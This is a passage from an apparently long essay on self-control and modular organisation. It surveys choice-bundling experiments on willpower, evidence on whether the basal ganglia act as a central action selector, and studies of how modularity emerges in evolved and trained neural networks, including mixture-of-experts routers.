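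Another group chose separately each time, but first heard that their present choice was the best guide to their later ones. These students were more patient than those who heard nothing, though less patient than those who chose for all five occasions at once. This group matters most to Ainslie's theory, because only a belief about the future linked their choices. But for money, the effect of the suggestion was not statistically significant, as Stein and Madden (2021) point out in *Choice bundling, unpacked*. The students may also have taken the suggestion as a hint about how they ought to choose.

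In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) let eight rats choose between a drink of sugar water now and a larger one three seconds later. In some sessions each press of a lever brought one drink, and in others it brought the chosen drink three times in a row. The rats waited more often when they chose for three drinks at once, and they could not have been acting on a hint from the experimenters. Calculated from the published statistics, the share of variation in choice explained by this bundling, after allowing for differences between rats and between reward sizes, was about 82 per cent in the first half of the experiment and 50 per cent in the second.

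A later experiment, *Effects of Reward Bundling on Male Rats' Preference for Larger–Later Food Rewards* (2013), found a significant effect for bundles of nine but not for bundles of three. The rats that had experienced bundles of nine also stayed more patient when they went back to single rewards. If the same thing happened in Ainslie and Monterosso's experiment, it would help explain why the difference shrank in the second half.

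Andre Hofmeyr, Ainslie and two colleagues repeated the money experiment with students, half of whom smoked. The smokers became more patient when they chose for all the occasions at once and when they heard the suggestion about their later choices, but the non-smokers did not. The review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* counts four bundling experiments, three with positive results.

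Stein and Madden noticed a flaw in the earlier human studies. Five payments are worth more than one, and people are more patient about large sums, so the larger total could have accounted for their patience. Stein and Madden kept the totals at $500 for the earlier option and $1,000 for the later one, and split each into one, three or nine instalments. They asked 252 American adults online how long they would wait, excluded 30 who failed attention checks, and worked out the delay at which people valued the two options equally. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponential formula, under which splitting the payments makes no difference.

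| Payments per choice | Delay people accepted | Hyperbolic prediction | Exponential prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | – | 266 days |
| 3 | 443 days | about 410 days | 266 days |
| 9 | 715 days | about 640 days | 266 days |

The number of payments accounted for about 10 per cent of the comparable variation, a moderate effect by the usual standards of psychology. The results are close to the hyperbolic prediction, though people differed too much for Stein and Madden to establish a match. The money was also hypothetical, and some people facing nine dates may simply have compared the totals. A later study, *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, found the effect its title describes in cigarette smokers, for whom delayed losses such as illness are an important reason to quit.

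These experiments show fairly well that people and animals become more patient when someone else ties their choices together. The evidence that people tie their own choices together is much weaker and comes mainly from the groups who heard the suggestion.

### Willpower with and without effort

In his 2021 article, Ainslie distinguishes two things that people call willpower. Suppression means keeping one's attention off a temptation, or refusing to reconsider a decision, and it takes effort for as long as the temptation lasts. Resolve means seeing the present choice as a test case, so that more depends on it. He compares them to ways a politician can save an unpopular measure. Resolve is like attaching the measure to a popular bill, because it ties tonight's sobriety to a year of health. Suppression is like refusing to let opponents speak while she controls the debate.

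Resolve may take little effort once a person trusts it. Orthodox Jews who smoke on other days but never on the Sabbath report that abstaining on the Sabbath is fairly easy, even though they give up a great deal of pleasure. Their reports are hard to reconcile with theories in which restraint always takes more effort as the temptation grows.

Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, reply that such people are no longer using resolve, but following a habit that resolve created earlier. Ainslie also calls it a habit, so the disagreement is partly about words. One could still test who is right by removing the precedent, as the angel does. People who abstain purely from habit should then carry on for a while, whereas people who abstain to protect a rule should stop abstaining at once.

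Other commentators doubted how much the theory explains. *Willpower is overrated* cites research in which people who tried to resist temptations in everyday life succeeded less than half the time, although other studies found better results. *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021) argues that animals rarely face choices that differ only in timing, and that people mainly learn to handle uncertainty. In his *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort* (2021), Ainslie observes that none of the 26 commentators seemed to dispute hyperbolic discounting itself.

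### Contracts between successive selves

Ainslie takes the idea of a self-enforcing contract from the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler. Such a contract holds when each side always expects to gain more from continued trust than from cheating. Economists call long-term agreements of this kind relational contracts, and those between Japanese carmakers and their suppliers are an example. A mind has no outside court to enforce agreements between its parts, so one would expect those agreements to be self-enforcing.

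The comparison is weakest when one side wants an exception. If a carmaker claims that a bad year excuses it from paying a fair price, the supplier can disagree. When the woman decides that New Year's Eve doesn't count, she is judging an exception that she gains from, and her later selves can disagree only after she has had the drink.

The supplier can also retaliate by refusing to work on the next model, but tomorrow's self can't retaliate against today's, which will no longer exist. Ainslie accepts this but argues that the threat is just as real without retaliation. A woman who breaks her diet today gives tomorrow's self less reason to keep it, and if tomorrow's self then breaks it too, she loses the future health she values today.

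This reply works only if she can't easily forgive herself. Tomorrow's self will face the same choice between 83 and 82, and could declare a fresh start. If she knew today that this would work, she would lose only today's larger reward by lapsing, and she would take the 60. So her confidence must be slow to recover after a lapse. Ainslie, Monterosso and two colleagues found some support for this in 2002, when they gave people false reports of a partner's moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Reported defections did more damage to cooperation, and for longer, than reported cooperation could repair. But those players were reacting to someone else, and people may forgive themselves more readily.

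A bargain between selves also needs something to remember past choices, recognise tonight's drink as the same kind of choice as last week's, and decide which exceptions count. Whatever makes these judgements might seem to be the arbiter that Ainslie removed. In *Willpower needs tactical skill*, Bermúdez raises the related problem that something must notice when a situation calls for willpower and choose the right form of it.

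Ainslie replies that farsighted abilities can develop by trial and error because they bring rewards, and that every interest can use them. An interest in drinking uses the same intelligence to find a loophole that an interest in sobriety uses to close it. He adds that no interest is permanently in charge. For example, a wish for revenge may have to restrain an urge to strike too soon, while a longer-term wish to keep one's friends restrains the wish for revenge.

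The rat experiment can't settle whether self-control needs an authority, because Ainslie and Monterosso's equipment bundled the rewards for the rats. But a memory that all the interests share need not be an authority. Toyota's association of suppliers, for example, can report cheating to its members without giving them orders. Researchers could test this with people who have trouble keeping track of their own behaviour. A diary of past lapses should restore much of their self-control if all it needs is a shared record, but should help much less if it needs an arbiter that can overrule the other parts.

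## Is there a central arbiter in the brain?

A person's interest in drinking and their interest in staying sober both act through the same hand, which can either reach for the glass or leave it alone. Nobody can yet locate either interest in the brain, but researchers can record and disturb the circuits that control the hand and look for something that determines which movement it makes.

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, call this the selection problem. Many systems in a brain work at the same time, and each can produce a movement, but they share one set of muscles. A good solution lets a system with a slight lead win quickly and keeps the losers from distorting the winner's movement. It also prevents dithering, the constant switching between two closely matched drives. Redgrave and colleagues propose that vertebrates solve the problem with a central switch, the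 basal ganglia, a group of connected cell clusters deep in the brain. The basal ganglia include the ventral striatum, which featured in the brain-scanning studies of impatience.

### The price of a connection

The brain could also select among competitors without a central selector. If each competitor inhibits all the others, a small lead grows, because the strongest competitor weakens its rivals and they then inhibit it less. But every pair of competitors needs a connection in each direction, so *n* competitors need *n*(*n* − 1) connections. With a central selector, each competitor needs only one connection to the selector and one back, for a total of 2*n*.

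| Competitors | Connections, mutual inhibition | Connections, central selector | Extra for one more competitor, mutual inhibition | Extra for one more competitor, central selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 380 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 | 200 | 2 |

This is a measurable transaction cost. Malone counted messages, which a brain can broadcast using fairly few resources, but a nerve fibre takes up space and needs energy even when it carries no message. It needs the same space and energy whether or not the competitors are honest.

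The count of connections assumes that every system conflicts with every other, which is too strong, since most people can walk and chew gum at the same time. If each system has to inhibit only *k* others, mutual inhibition among *n* systems needs *nk* connections, and a central selector saves wiring only when *k* is more than two. The argument for a central selector is therefore strongest for muscles that many systems use.

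The count also leaves out the wiring inside the selector. Redgrave and colleagues think that competing signals inhibit one another there, which could require another 380 connections for 20 competitors. These would be short, whereas connections to and between the systems are long because the systems are spread across the brain. The central arrangement would then need 40 long connections and 380 short ones, compared with 380 long ones without a selector. It would still use fewer resources if a short connection used less than about nine-tenths as much as a long one.

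So a central selector would have been worth having as brains grew. Redgrave and colleagues don't claim that the basal ganglia do all the selecting, and they expect much selection elsewhere in the brain to happen without any switch.

### Lifting one brake

The basal ganglia could select an action without sending any command to the muscles. Their output neurons fire constantly, which inhibits the brain's movement centres. A system that is ready to act, such as the one for feeding, sends its command to the movement centres, and a branch of the same pathway carries a copy to the basal ganglia. The strength of the copy reflects how urgent the action is.

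In the striatum, the main input area, the copy excites neurons that inhibit the output neurons for feeding, which takes the brake off feeding. The copy also excites the output neurons for all actions through the subthalamic nucleus, which keeps the brakes on the other actions. The feeding command, already at the movement centres, can now take effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strength of the brake on each action is 10, plus 0.4 times the sum of all the signals, minus that action's own signal, with a minimum of zero.

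| | Feeding | Drinking | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals before a fox appears | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Brakes | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Signals after a fox appears | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Brakes | 22 | 52 | 0 |

The rule fails if the fox is far away and the signal for escape is only 50. The brakes are then 6, 36 and 16, and the animal does nothing. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that a system already in control gets extra support through a feedback loop. If the loop adds 20 to the signal for feeding, the brake on feeding returns to zero and the animal carries on eating. The same feedback also prevents dithering between actions.

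Some of the evidence comes from animals in which the basal ganglia's output neurons, which normally hold movements back, have been silenced. When researchers injected a drug into a rat's substantia nigra to silence some of these neurons, the rat couldn't resist turning towards anything that touched its whiskers and biting it. Monkeys given similar treatments moved their eyes compulsively. Parkinson's disease has the opposite effect, and people with it have trouble starting movements and switching between them. Rats that have lost most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, still eat, groom, mate and defend themselves, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these behaviours.

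Computer models show that such a circuit can select actions. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave published an influential one in 2001, and *Selection of cortical dynamics for motor behaviour by the basal ganglia* combines its scheme with a model of the cortex. *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia* sets connection strengths to match biological measurements, without requiring the circuit to select anything, and the circuit still selects actions. This partly answers the concern that modellers find selection because they build it in.

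*Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* describes a robot that had to forage like a hungry rat. Such a rat keeps to the walls of an arena before it ventures into the centre for food, which it then carries to a sheltered corner. Dopamine is a chemical that makes the striatum more responsive. With less simulated dopamine, the robot slowed down and eventually couldn't start moving. With too much, its movements included fragments of losing actions. The slowing resembles that seen in Parkinson's disease, in which the cells that supply dopamine die. But a working model shows only that the brain could select actions this way.

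### Competition without a switch

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek doubts that the brain has a separate mechanism for choosing. In 2007 he proposed the affordance competition hypothesis. An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible, such as grasping a cup within reach. According to Cisek, the brain regions that guide movement prepare several such actions at once, and the choice emerges from competition between them, influenced by information from other regions. In an experiment he and John Kalaska reported in 2005, monkeys saw two possible targets before a cue showed which was correct. Until the cue appeared, neurons for both directions were active in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements.

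Cisek later called the result of this competition a distributed consensus. The regions are connected in both directions, so a strong lead for an action in one spreads to the others, and the animal commits to an action once they broadly agree. That would make the competing actions something like a coalition, because they adjust to one another without a standing arbiter.

Cisek and David Thura tested the idea with a guessing game. Fifteen tokens jump one at a time, every 200 milliseconds, from a central circle to one of two targets, and a monkey has to reach for the target that will end up with more of them. If it guesses early, the remaining tokens jump faster, so guessing after five tokens saves half a second in a "slow" block of trials and a second and a half in a "fast" one. Thura and Cisek think the monkey commits to a target when the evidence for it, multiplied by a growing urgency signal,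 reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 12, for example, evidence of 6 is enough when urgency is 2, and evidence of 2 is enough when urgency is 6. In *Modulation of Premotor and Primary Motor Cortical Activity during Volitional Adjustments* (2016), they interpret activity in the premotor and motor cortex as a contest between movement plans, influenced by both evidence and urgency.

In 2017 Thura and Cisek reported on neurons in the globus pallidus, which includes one of the basal ganglia's output areas. While the monkeys were deliberating, the activity of these neurons revealed little about their eventual choice of target. It reflected the choice only after activity in the premotor and motor cortex showed that the monkey had committed. Before that, many of the neurons reflected the growing urgency. Thura and Cisek concluded that the basal ganglia control the urgency of commitment and do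 not select the target.

*Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (Thura, Cabana and colleagues, 2022) analysed 736 neurons from two monkeys, 107 of them in the globus pallidus. Activity there during deliberation mainly followed urgency, while activity in part of the prefrontal cortex mainly followed the evidence. Within each region, the neurons did not form separate groups for deciding and for moving. *Turning decisions into actions* interprets the result to mean that the two signals meet in the premotor and motor cortex, where rising urgency turns a mild competition between actions into one that a single action wins.

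If this is right, the basal ganglia resemble a chairman who decides when the committee votes but doesn't choose between the proposals. The timing can still affect the result. In some of Thura's trials the first few tokens favoured the wrong target, so an early decision could differ from a late one.

The game is a narrow test, however, because both options are reaches with the same arm for the same reward, whereas Redgrave and colleagues were concerned with systems that are far apart in the brain. An animal might choose between left and right in its motor cortex and still need the basal ganglia to choose between eating and running away. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier (2014), in *On the challenges and mechanisms of embodied decisions*, themselves stress that animals acting in real time face problems that are absent from classic economic choices.

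### Disturbing the basal ganglia

Experiments that disturb the basal ganglia give conflicting results. *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways* reports that changing the activity of either of the two main pathways in mice changed which option they chose. The direct pathway, which reduces inhibition of actions, had an effect that rose steadily with its activity, while the indirect pathway's effect was strongest at a middle level of activity. These results support a role for the basal ganglia in selection.

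Other researchers think the basal ganglia control how an animal carries out an action. Dudman and Krakauer, in *The basal ganglia*, argue that the circuit sets the vigour of a movement, meaning its speed, size and frequency. Later experiments from Dudman's laboratory, described in Neuroscience News' *Research Rewrites Striatum’s Role in Action and Movement*, suggest that the striatum helps to specify details of an action, such as the angle of a reach, rather than select the action. In 2008, Michel Desmurget and Robert Turner silenced part of the globus pallidus in monkeys. The animals' reaches became slower and shorter but started on time and in the right direction. The monkeys had been shown where to reach, though, so they did not have to select an action.

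Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019) propose in *The Urge to Decide and Act* that one signal affects both how soon an animal commits itself (urgency) and how energetically it then moves (vigour). This makes the experiments on mice harder to interpret, because a treatment that weakened one movement would make the alternative more likely to win, as in Bénabou and Pycia's contest. A change in choice therefore doesn't prove that the researchers disturbed an arbiter.

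*The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* describes a physical difficulty for any central selector. The basal ganglia's output areas have far fewer neurons than the regions that send them signals or the regions they influence. Neurons that signal by falling silent also can't convey much information. The paper proposes that each target combines signals from many output neurons, so a small set of neurons can produce many patterns. If so, one brake per action is too simple a picture. The bottleneck also fits the earlier point that a simple arbiter has to work from summaries.

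### Recording from the whole brain

If one region made the choice and the others carried it out, signs of the choice should appear first in the region that made it. Until recently, the timing was hard to compare because different laboratories recorded from different regions during different tasks. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of research groups, gave the same task to 139 mice in 12 laboratories. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 separate signals. Some mixed several neurons, while 75,708 came from clearly isolated single neurons.

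A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre and earn a drop of water. For long runs of trials, the patch was four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other. On some trials there was no patch, so the mouse could only guess from experience. The mice were right on 81 per cent of all trials and on 59 per cent of those without a patch.

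In the last tenth of a second before the mouse turned the wheel, about 4 per cent of the neurons fired differently depending on the direction of the turn, after allowing for the patch and the likelier side. These neurons were in the cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. The signals were strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and relatively weak across much of the cortex, where many theories place decisions. Some of the earliest signals appeared almost simultaneously in the thalamus and several cortical areas.

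Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the data rule out a model in which only a few systems produce a given behaviour. They add that the data can't show whether the systems contribute differently to the decision. Some regions may simply receive a copy of the command so that they can prepare for the movement, just as everyone in a company may know about a decision that one manager made. Scientists have also silenced regions with clear decision signals and sometimes found little effect on behaviour.

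The nearly simultaneous start fits a consensus better than a single source, but it is weak evidence, because the timing comes from recordings pooled across mice and sessions. Newer probes can record more regions together. In the preprint *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded through 3,072 channels while mice made complicated sequences of licks, and traced where and when signs of their motor decisions emerged across more than 20 regions. Such recordings let researchers follow a single decision from region to region, but they can't show what one region could make another do.

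### An animal with most of its neurons in its arms

An octopus's limbs control much more of their own movement. About two-thirds of its roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms. In 2001, Germán Sumbre, Binyamin Hochner and colleagues cut the nerves between an octopus's arm and its brain and stimulated the arm. The arm reached out, with a bend travelling from its base towards its tip, much as it does in an intact animal.

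To bring food to its mouth, an octopus bends an arm as if it had an elbow. Researchers found that two waves of muscle activity travel towards each other along the arm and that the elbow forms where they meet, so the brain doesn't have to calculate where the joint should go. This saves a great deal of communication, because an arm without bones can bend almost anywhere.

The octopus's brain can still influence where an arm goes. In 2011, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues trained octopuses to guide one arm through a transparent maze to food that they could see but the arm couldn't smell or taste on the way. Information from the eyes must have reached the arm through the brain. Vertebrates also divide control of movement between the brain and the rest of the nervous system, though to a lesser degree. For example, circuits in a cat's spinal cord can produce stepping movements without the brain.

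### Selector and executive

Even if the basal ganglia do select actions, no part of them has to want food or safety. In the fox example, the circuit compares signals from other systems. If someone artificially raised the feeding signal, the circuit would select eating while the fox approached. An executive, by contrast, has a goal and can stick to it when the strongest signal favours something else.

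A diver who holds her breath seems to need an executive. If her urge to inhale has a strength of 80 and her intention to stay down has a strength of 60, a selector that only picks the stronger would let her inhale. Something has to strengthen the intention or weaken the urge. An executive could therefore work through the selector by changing its inputs, but the studies of dieters' prefrontal cortex didn't establish that such an executive exists. Rats without most of their cortex can still switch between eating, grooming and defence, so selection can continue without any executive the cortex might contain.

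The selector has a little authority of its own, because its feedback sometimes keeps a slightly weaker competitor in control. It can also handle new combinations of signals, but it does so by applying the same comparison each time, and Coase's shopkeeper does more than that.

### How the predictions fare

The evidence for central selection is strongest where many systems need the same muscles for incompatible movements, as with the monkeys' compulsive eye movements. Incompatible uses and the resources needed for wiring explain this pattern without asset specificity. None of these experiments measured what an animal would lose by switching actions, so they don't test whether its muscles become temporarily specific to the current action.

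The theory also predicted that specialised partners would need more central direction when they often had to respond together to surprises, but the evidence fits this prediction less well. The rats whose brakes had failed could still coordinate head and mouth well enough to bite a moving object, and the segments of a severed octopus arm coordinated a reach. Neither case is a clean test, because nobody measured how specialised the partners were, and some other centre may have coordinated the rats' movements. But the octopus result fits Baldwin's view that a dense module needs no planner.

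Vision seems to work without going through an arbiter, as the theory predicted for generic services. In the mouse recordings, the main visual areas responded roughly 40 milliseconds after the patch appeared, while midbrain and hindbrain regions that also carried choice signals responded to it only after 100 milliseconds or more. The basal ganglia do control where the eyes point, but that is the resource the drives can't share. Redgrave and colleagues suspect that the circuit may also ration attention and memory. If that rationing extended to visual processing itself, it would count against the prediction.

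Finally, the theory predicts that parts under strong central direction will have weak incentives. But dopamine released after an unexpected reward probably strengthens the connections that helped select the successful action, making that action easier to select next time. If the basal ganglia are an arbiter, they combine central control with fairly strong incentives, which Tadelis and Williamson called a recipe for conflict. The combination may do less harm in a brain, because the food feeds the whole animal.

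## When do evolved and trained neural networks become modular?

Researchers can use artificial neural networks to test whether a larger penalty on wiring changes how a network divides into parts, which they can't test by rerunning the evolution of the brain. These networks consist of simple units joined by links whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Researchers know every link, and they can choose the network's task and how heavily to penalize its links.

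### Counting links

The usual measure of modularity, called Q, comes from Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. It takes a proposed division of a network into groups and finds the share of links that lie inside the groups. It then subtracts the share one would expect if the links were random but each unit had as many as before. In the notation of *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026), slightly simplified, the formula is

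Q = Σ (eₖ − aₖ²)

where eₖ is the share of all links that lie inside group *k*, and aₖ is the share of all link ends that belong to it.

Suppose six units form two triangles, ABC and DEF, and one more link joins C to D. Each triangle contains three of the seven links and half of the fourteen link ends, so Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or 0.36.

| Division | Share of links inside groups | Share expected at random | Q |
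|---|---|---|---|
| ABC and DEF | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| ABD and CEF | 0.29 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| All six in one group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Q is hard to interpret without a comparison. It can't exceed 0.5 for two groups of equal size, or 1 − 1/*g* for *g* such groups. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) reports that the highest possible Q usually rises with the size of the network, and that random networks can have a high Q by chance.

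Q also measures only structural modularity, meaning how the links cluster. Researchers have to test separately whether a network is functionally modular, meaning that its parts do different jobs.

### Goals that change but keep their parts

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated the evolution of small networks. In one of their tasks, a network received eight pixels, and certain patterns in the left or right half counted as objects. The networks did not evolve modules when the goal stayed the same, but they did when it kept switching, for example from finding objects on both sides to finding one on either side. Both goals require the network to check each side, and only the last step differs.

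Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations. For an even simpler example, suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs. In its first task, both inputs and both target outputs are 1. The network can copy each input to its own output or send the average of the inputs to both outputs. In the second task, the inputs are 1 and −1, and the outputs should match them. Copying still works, but averaging gives 0. If the tasks alternate, evolution has to rewire an averaging network at every change, while a network that keeps the two halves separate works for both tasks.

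Repeated change had the opposite effect in Marengo and Dosi's switch model, where it favoured larger blocks, probably because Kashtan and Alon's changes left the solutions to the subproblems intact. Other kinds of change may not produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks whose targets kept alternating. The networks did not become more modular under any settings, even when only half of the target changed.

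### Links that cost something

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that modules could evolve even when the goal never changed. They used the retina task, and networks had to detect whether there were objects on both sides. In each run, a population of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations. In 50 runs, selection favoured only performance. In another 50, it also favoured a lower connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of a network's links. The last two rows of the table come from another experiment, in which networks that already performed perfectly had to adapt to a new goal.

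| Median result, except where stated | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers | 98 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

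Many non-modular networks can solve the task perfectly, so selection for performance alone does not eliminate them. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs are modular. Penalizing the number of links instead of their length had a similar effect. There was no such effect when mutations simply removed links more often than they added them, so modules needed selection against networks with high connection costs.

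The penalty on links also increased Q, though by less, on a task that doesn't divide into parts. The networks had to detect whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. A boundary between modules can therefore result from the penalty on links even when the task has no natural division.

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, extended the work to nested problems. Their networks had to combine eight inputs in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and then combine those into one answer. Networks evolved with a connection cost solved significantly more of the intermediate steps than networks evolved without one, which tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer. When the researchers kept the connection cost but also selected against modularity, Q fell to about the level of the networks evolved without a cost,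 but the networks still solved more of the steps than those did. A computation can therefore be nested even when the wiring has no clear modules.

The "hierarchy" in the title means nesting, not authority. Its numerical measure compares how much of the network each unit can reach through its outgoing links. Signals in these networks run from eight inputs to one output, so the units with the greatest reach are at the input end, and they have no authority over the others.

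### What ordinary training produces

Most modern networks learn by gradient descent, which gradually reduces the whole network's error. According to *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), gradient descent tends not to produce modular solutions even when the tasks are modular.

Earlier measurements gave mixed results. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) divided trained networks into twelve groups and measured how much of each group's connection strength led outside it. Because a few strong weights can make any network look clustered, they compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Each of six large networks trained to classify photographs was more clustered than 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. Smaller image networks were often no more clustered than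 their copies. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for functional modules by freezing a trained network's weights and searching for the smallest set that could still do one part of the network's job. Networks that had learned to add and multiply used partly different weights for the two operations, particularly in the middle layers.

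But the networks did not reuse a module when they needed the same operation twice. One network learned to calculate *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* from separate inputs. When the researchers removed the weights it needed for the first sum, its accuracy fell to 20 per cent on that sum but was still 94 per cent on the second. The network had evidently learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing one adder is hard to learn because the same weights have to both direct the numbers to the adder and process them.

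### Modules that don't specialise

If structure were a good guide to function, two densely connected modules with few links between them would do different jobs. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this with two modules of 100 units, each of which saw a different handwritten digit. The network had to return the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second otherwise. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and pass on only whether it was odd or even.

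When a fraction *p* of the possible links between the modules is present, the modularity Q is (1 − *p*)/(2(1 + *p*)). Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways, one of which was to check which module contained the weights needed to recognise each digit.

| Links in each direction, out of 10,000 | Q | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.35 | Little or none |
| 1,100 | 0.40 | Begins to rise substantially on one measure |
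| 100 | 0.49 | Begins to rise on the other two |
| 1 | 0.50 | High on all three |

A network's wiring can look quite modular even when both halves process both digits. In this example, the halves specialized only when there were almost no links between them.

In later experiments, Béna and Goodman (2025, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*) studied what else makes modules specialise. The two digits had to vary fairly independently for modules to specialise, because when one digit can be inferred from the other, there is less pressure on each module to process only its own. Modules that both received both digits also specialised once each became too small to recognise both. Specialisation was weaker when the modules competed to supply the final answer than when they contributed to a shared output.

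These networks are tiny, and a brain may behave differently. But the results are a reason not to assume that a cluster on an anatomical map has a specialized function. They also show why Clune and colleagues were right to trace the left and right inputs as well as calculate Q.

### A price on weights

Training can include something like a connection cost. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network to calculate *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*) from the same two numbers. They added a penalty on the size of every weight, which pushes many weights to zero. They then kept only the weights that mattered most for one calculation.

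With a strong enough penalty, each of these small subnetworks did its own calculation nearly as well as the full network, but did the other calculations less well. The researchers also scored how concentrated each weight's importance was on particular calculations. In the deepest layer, the median score was 0.88 with a fairly strong penalty and 0.28 without one. The first layer stayed much less specialised. A different penalty, which shrinks weights without removing many of them, had a much weaker effect.

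Shi and colleagues also reproduced *a*(*a* + *b*) without further training by connecting some of the subnetworks in new ways. This is closer to reuse than anything Csordás and colleagues found, although the experimenters made the new connections themselves. The network had a separate set of outputs for each calculation, which probably encouraged the layers near the outputs to specialise.

Noise can have a similar effect. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* reports that networks trained on modular tasks became modular when the noise in each unit grew with its activity, but not when the noise was constant or absent. One possible reason is that a network can make constant noise negligible by strengthening its signals, whereas noise that grows with the signal continues to cause interference through every unnecessary link.

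Large language models also contain specialised components. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. In 18 models, they identified units that responded more to sentences than to strings of non-words. Switching off these units made the models much worse at language tasks, while switching off random units did not. They found comparable units for reasoning or social understanding in only some of the models.

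### How a router assigns work

Engineers build the division into a mixture-of-experts language model. Some of its layers contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word).

The router receives the token as a list of numbers. To score each expert, it multiplies these numbers by that expert's learned weights and adds up the results. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, and the router always picks the top two. It gives them shares proportional to *e*² and *e*¹, which are 73 and 27 per cent. Only those two experts process the token, which saves computation, and the layer adds their outputs together in those proportions.

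Training adjusts the router and the experts together. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues found that their router tended to keep sending inputs to the same few experts. Those experts got more training, so they improved and the router used them even more. Engineers usually counter this by penalising uneven use, which resembles Chai's proposal to guarantee every module a minimum share of resources. But *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining* (2025) notes that such balancing can hinder specialisation.

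The word "expert" can also mislead, because whether experts specialise by subject depends on the model. In 2024 the French company Mistral AI found no obvious specialisation by topic in its Mixtral model. The choice of expert more closely followed features such as the indentation of computer code. Later that year, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found clearer specialisation by subject in their own model, OLMoE.

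A router is an arbiter because it determines which experts process a token, and they can't override its choice. It also avoids the homunculus regress, because it is far smaller than the experts and, like the selector that Redgrave and colleagues describe in the brain, needs no aims of its own. In Mixtral, each router has about 33,000 weights, while a single expert has about 176 million. But engineers put the router there, so its existence is no evidence that modules would acquire an arbiter on their own.

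### Is a connection cost a transaction cost?

For Clune and colleagues, the cost of a connection includes the resources needed to build and maintain it, the energy needed to send signals along it, and the delay. Coase's costs came from bargaining with a partner and checking on him. The cost in the simulations is more like the cost of shipping goods, because it depends on distance and is the same whether the link carries a request or an order.

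Coase also explained where a firm ends by comparing costs inside it with costs on the market, but the simulations penalize links within and between modules by the same rule, in proportion to the square of a link's length. Modules form because a network can avoid most of this penalty, and lose little performance, by dropping links between units whose signals are of little use to each other.

A connection cost may therefore explain where the boundaries fall. By leaving few links across them, it may even create the places where Baldwin would expect trade to be cheapest. But it doesn't explain who makes the decisions that involve both sides of a boundary. A modular retina network combines the results from the left and right near its output. By choosing which networks reproduce, the experimenters determine whether the network requires objects on both sides or only one. The two halves don't bargain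 over this or give each other orders.

Mengistu and colleagues cite work suggesting that a tree of communication links is best for companies and armies when links are costly. Connecting every pair in a group of ten people takes 45 links, while a tree takes only nine. But as with Malone's central desk, you can't tell from the number of links whether the person at the centre gives orders or only passes on messages.

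Researchers could test Coase's idea more directly by setting separate penalties for links that let one part block another and links that only carry information, and then varying how often the parts have to adjust together. If a central part that could block the others evolved as joint adjustments became more frequent, even though it used more wiring, the penalty on connections alone would not explain it.

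### Modules without goals

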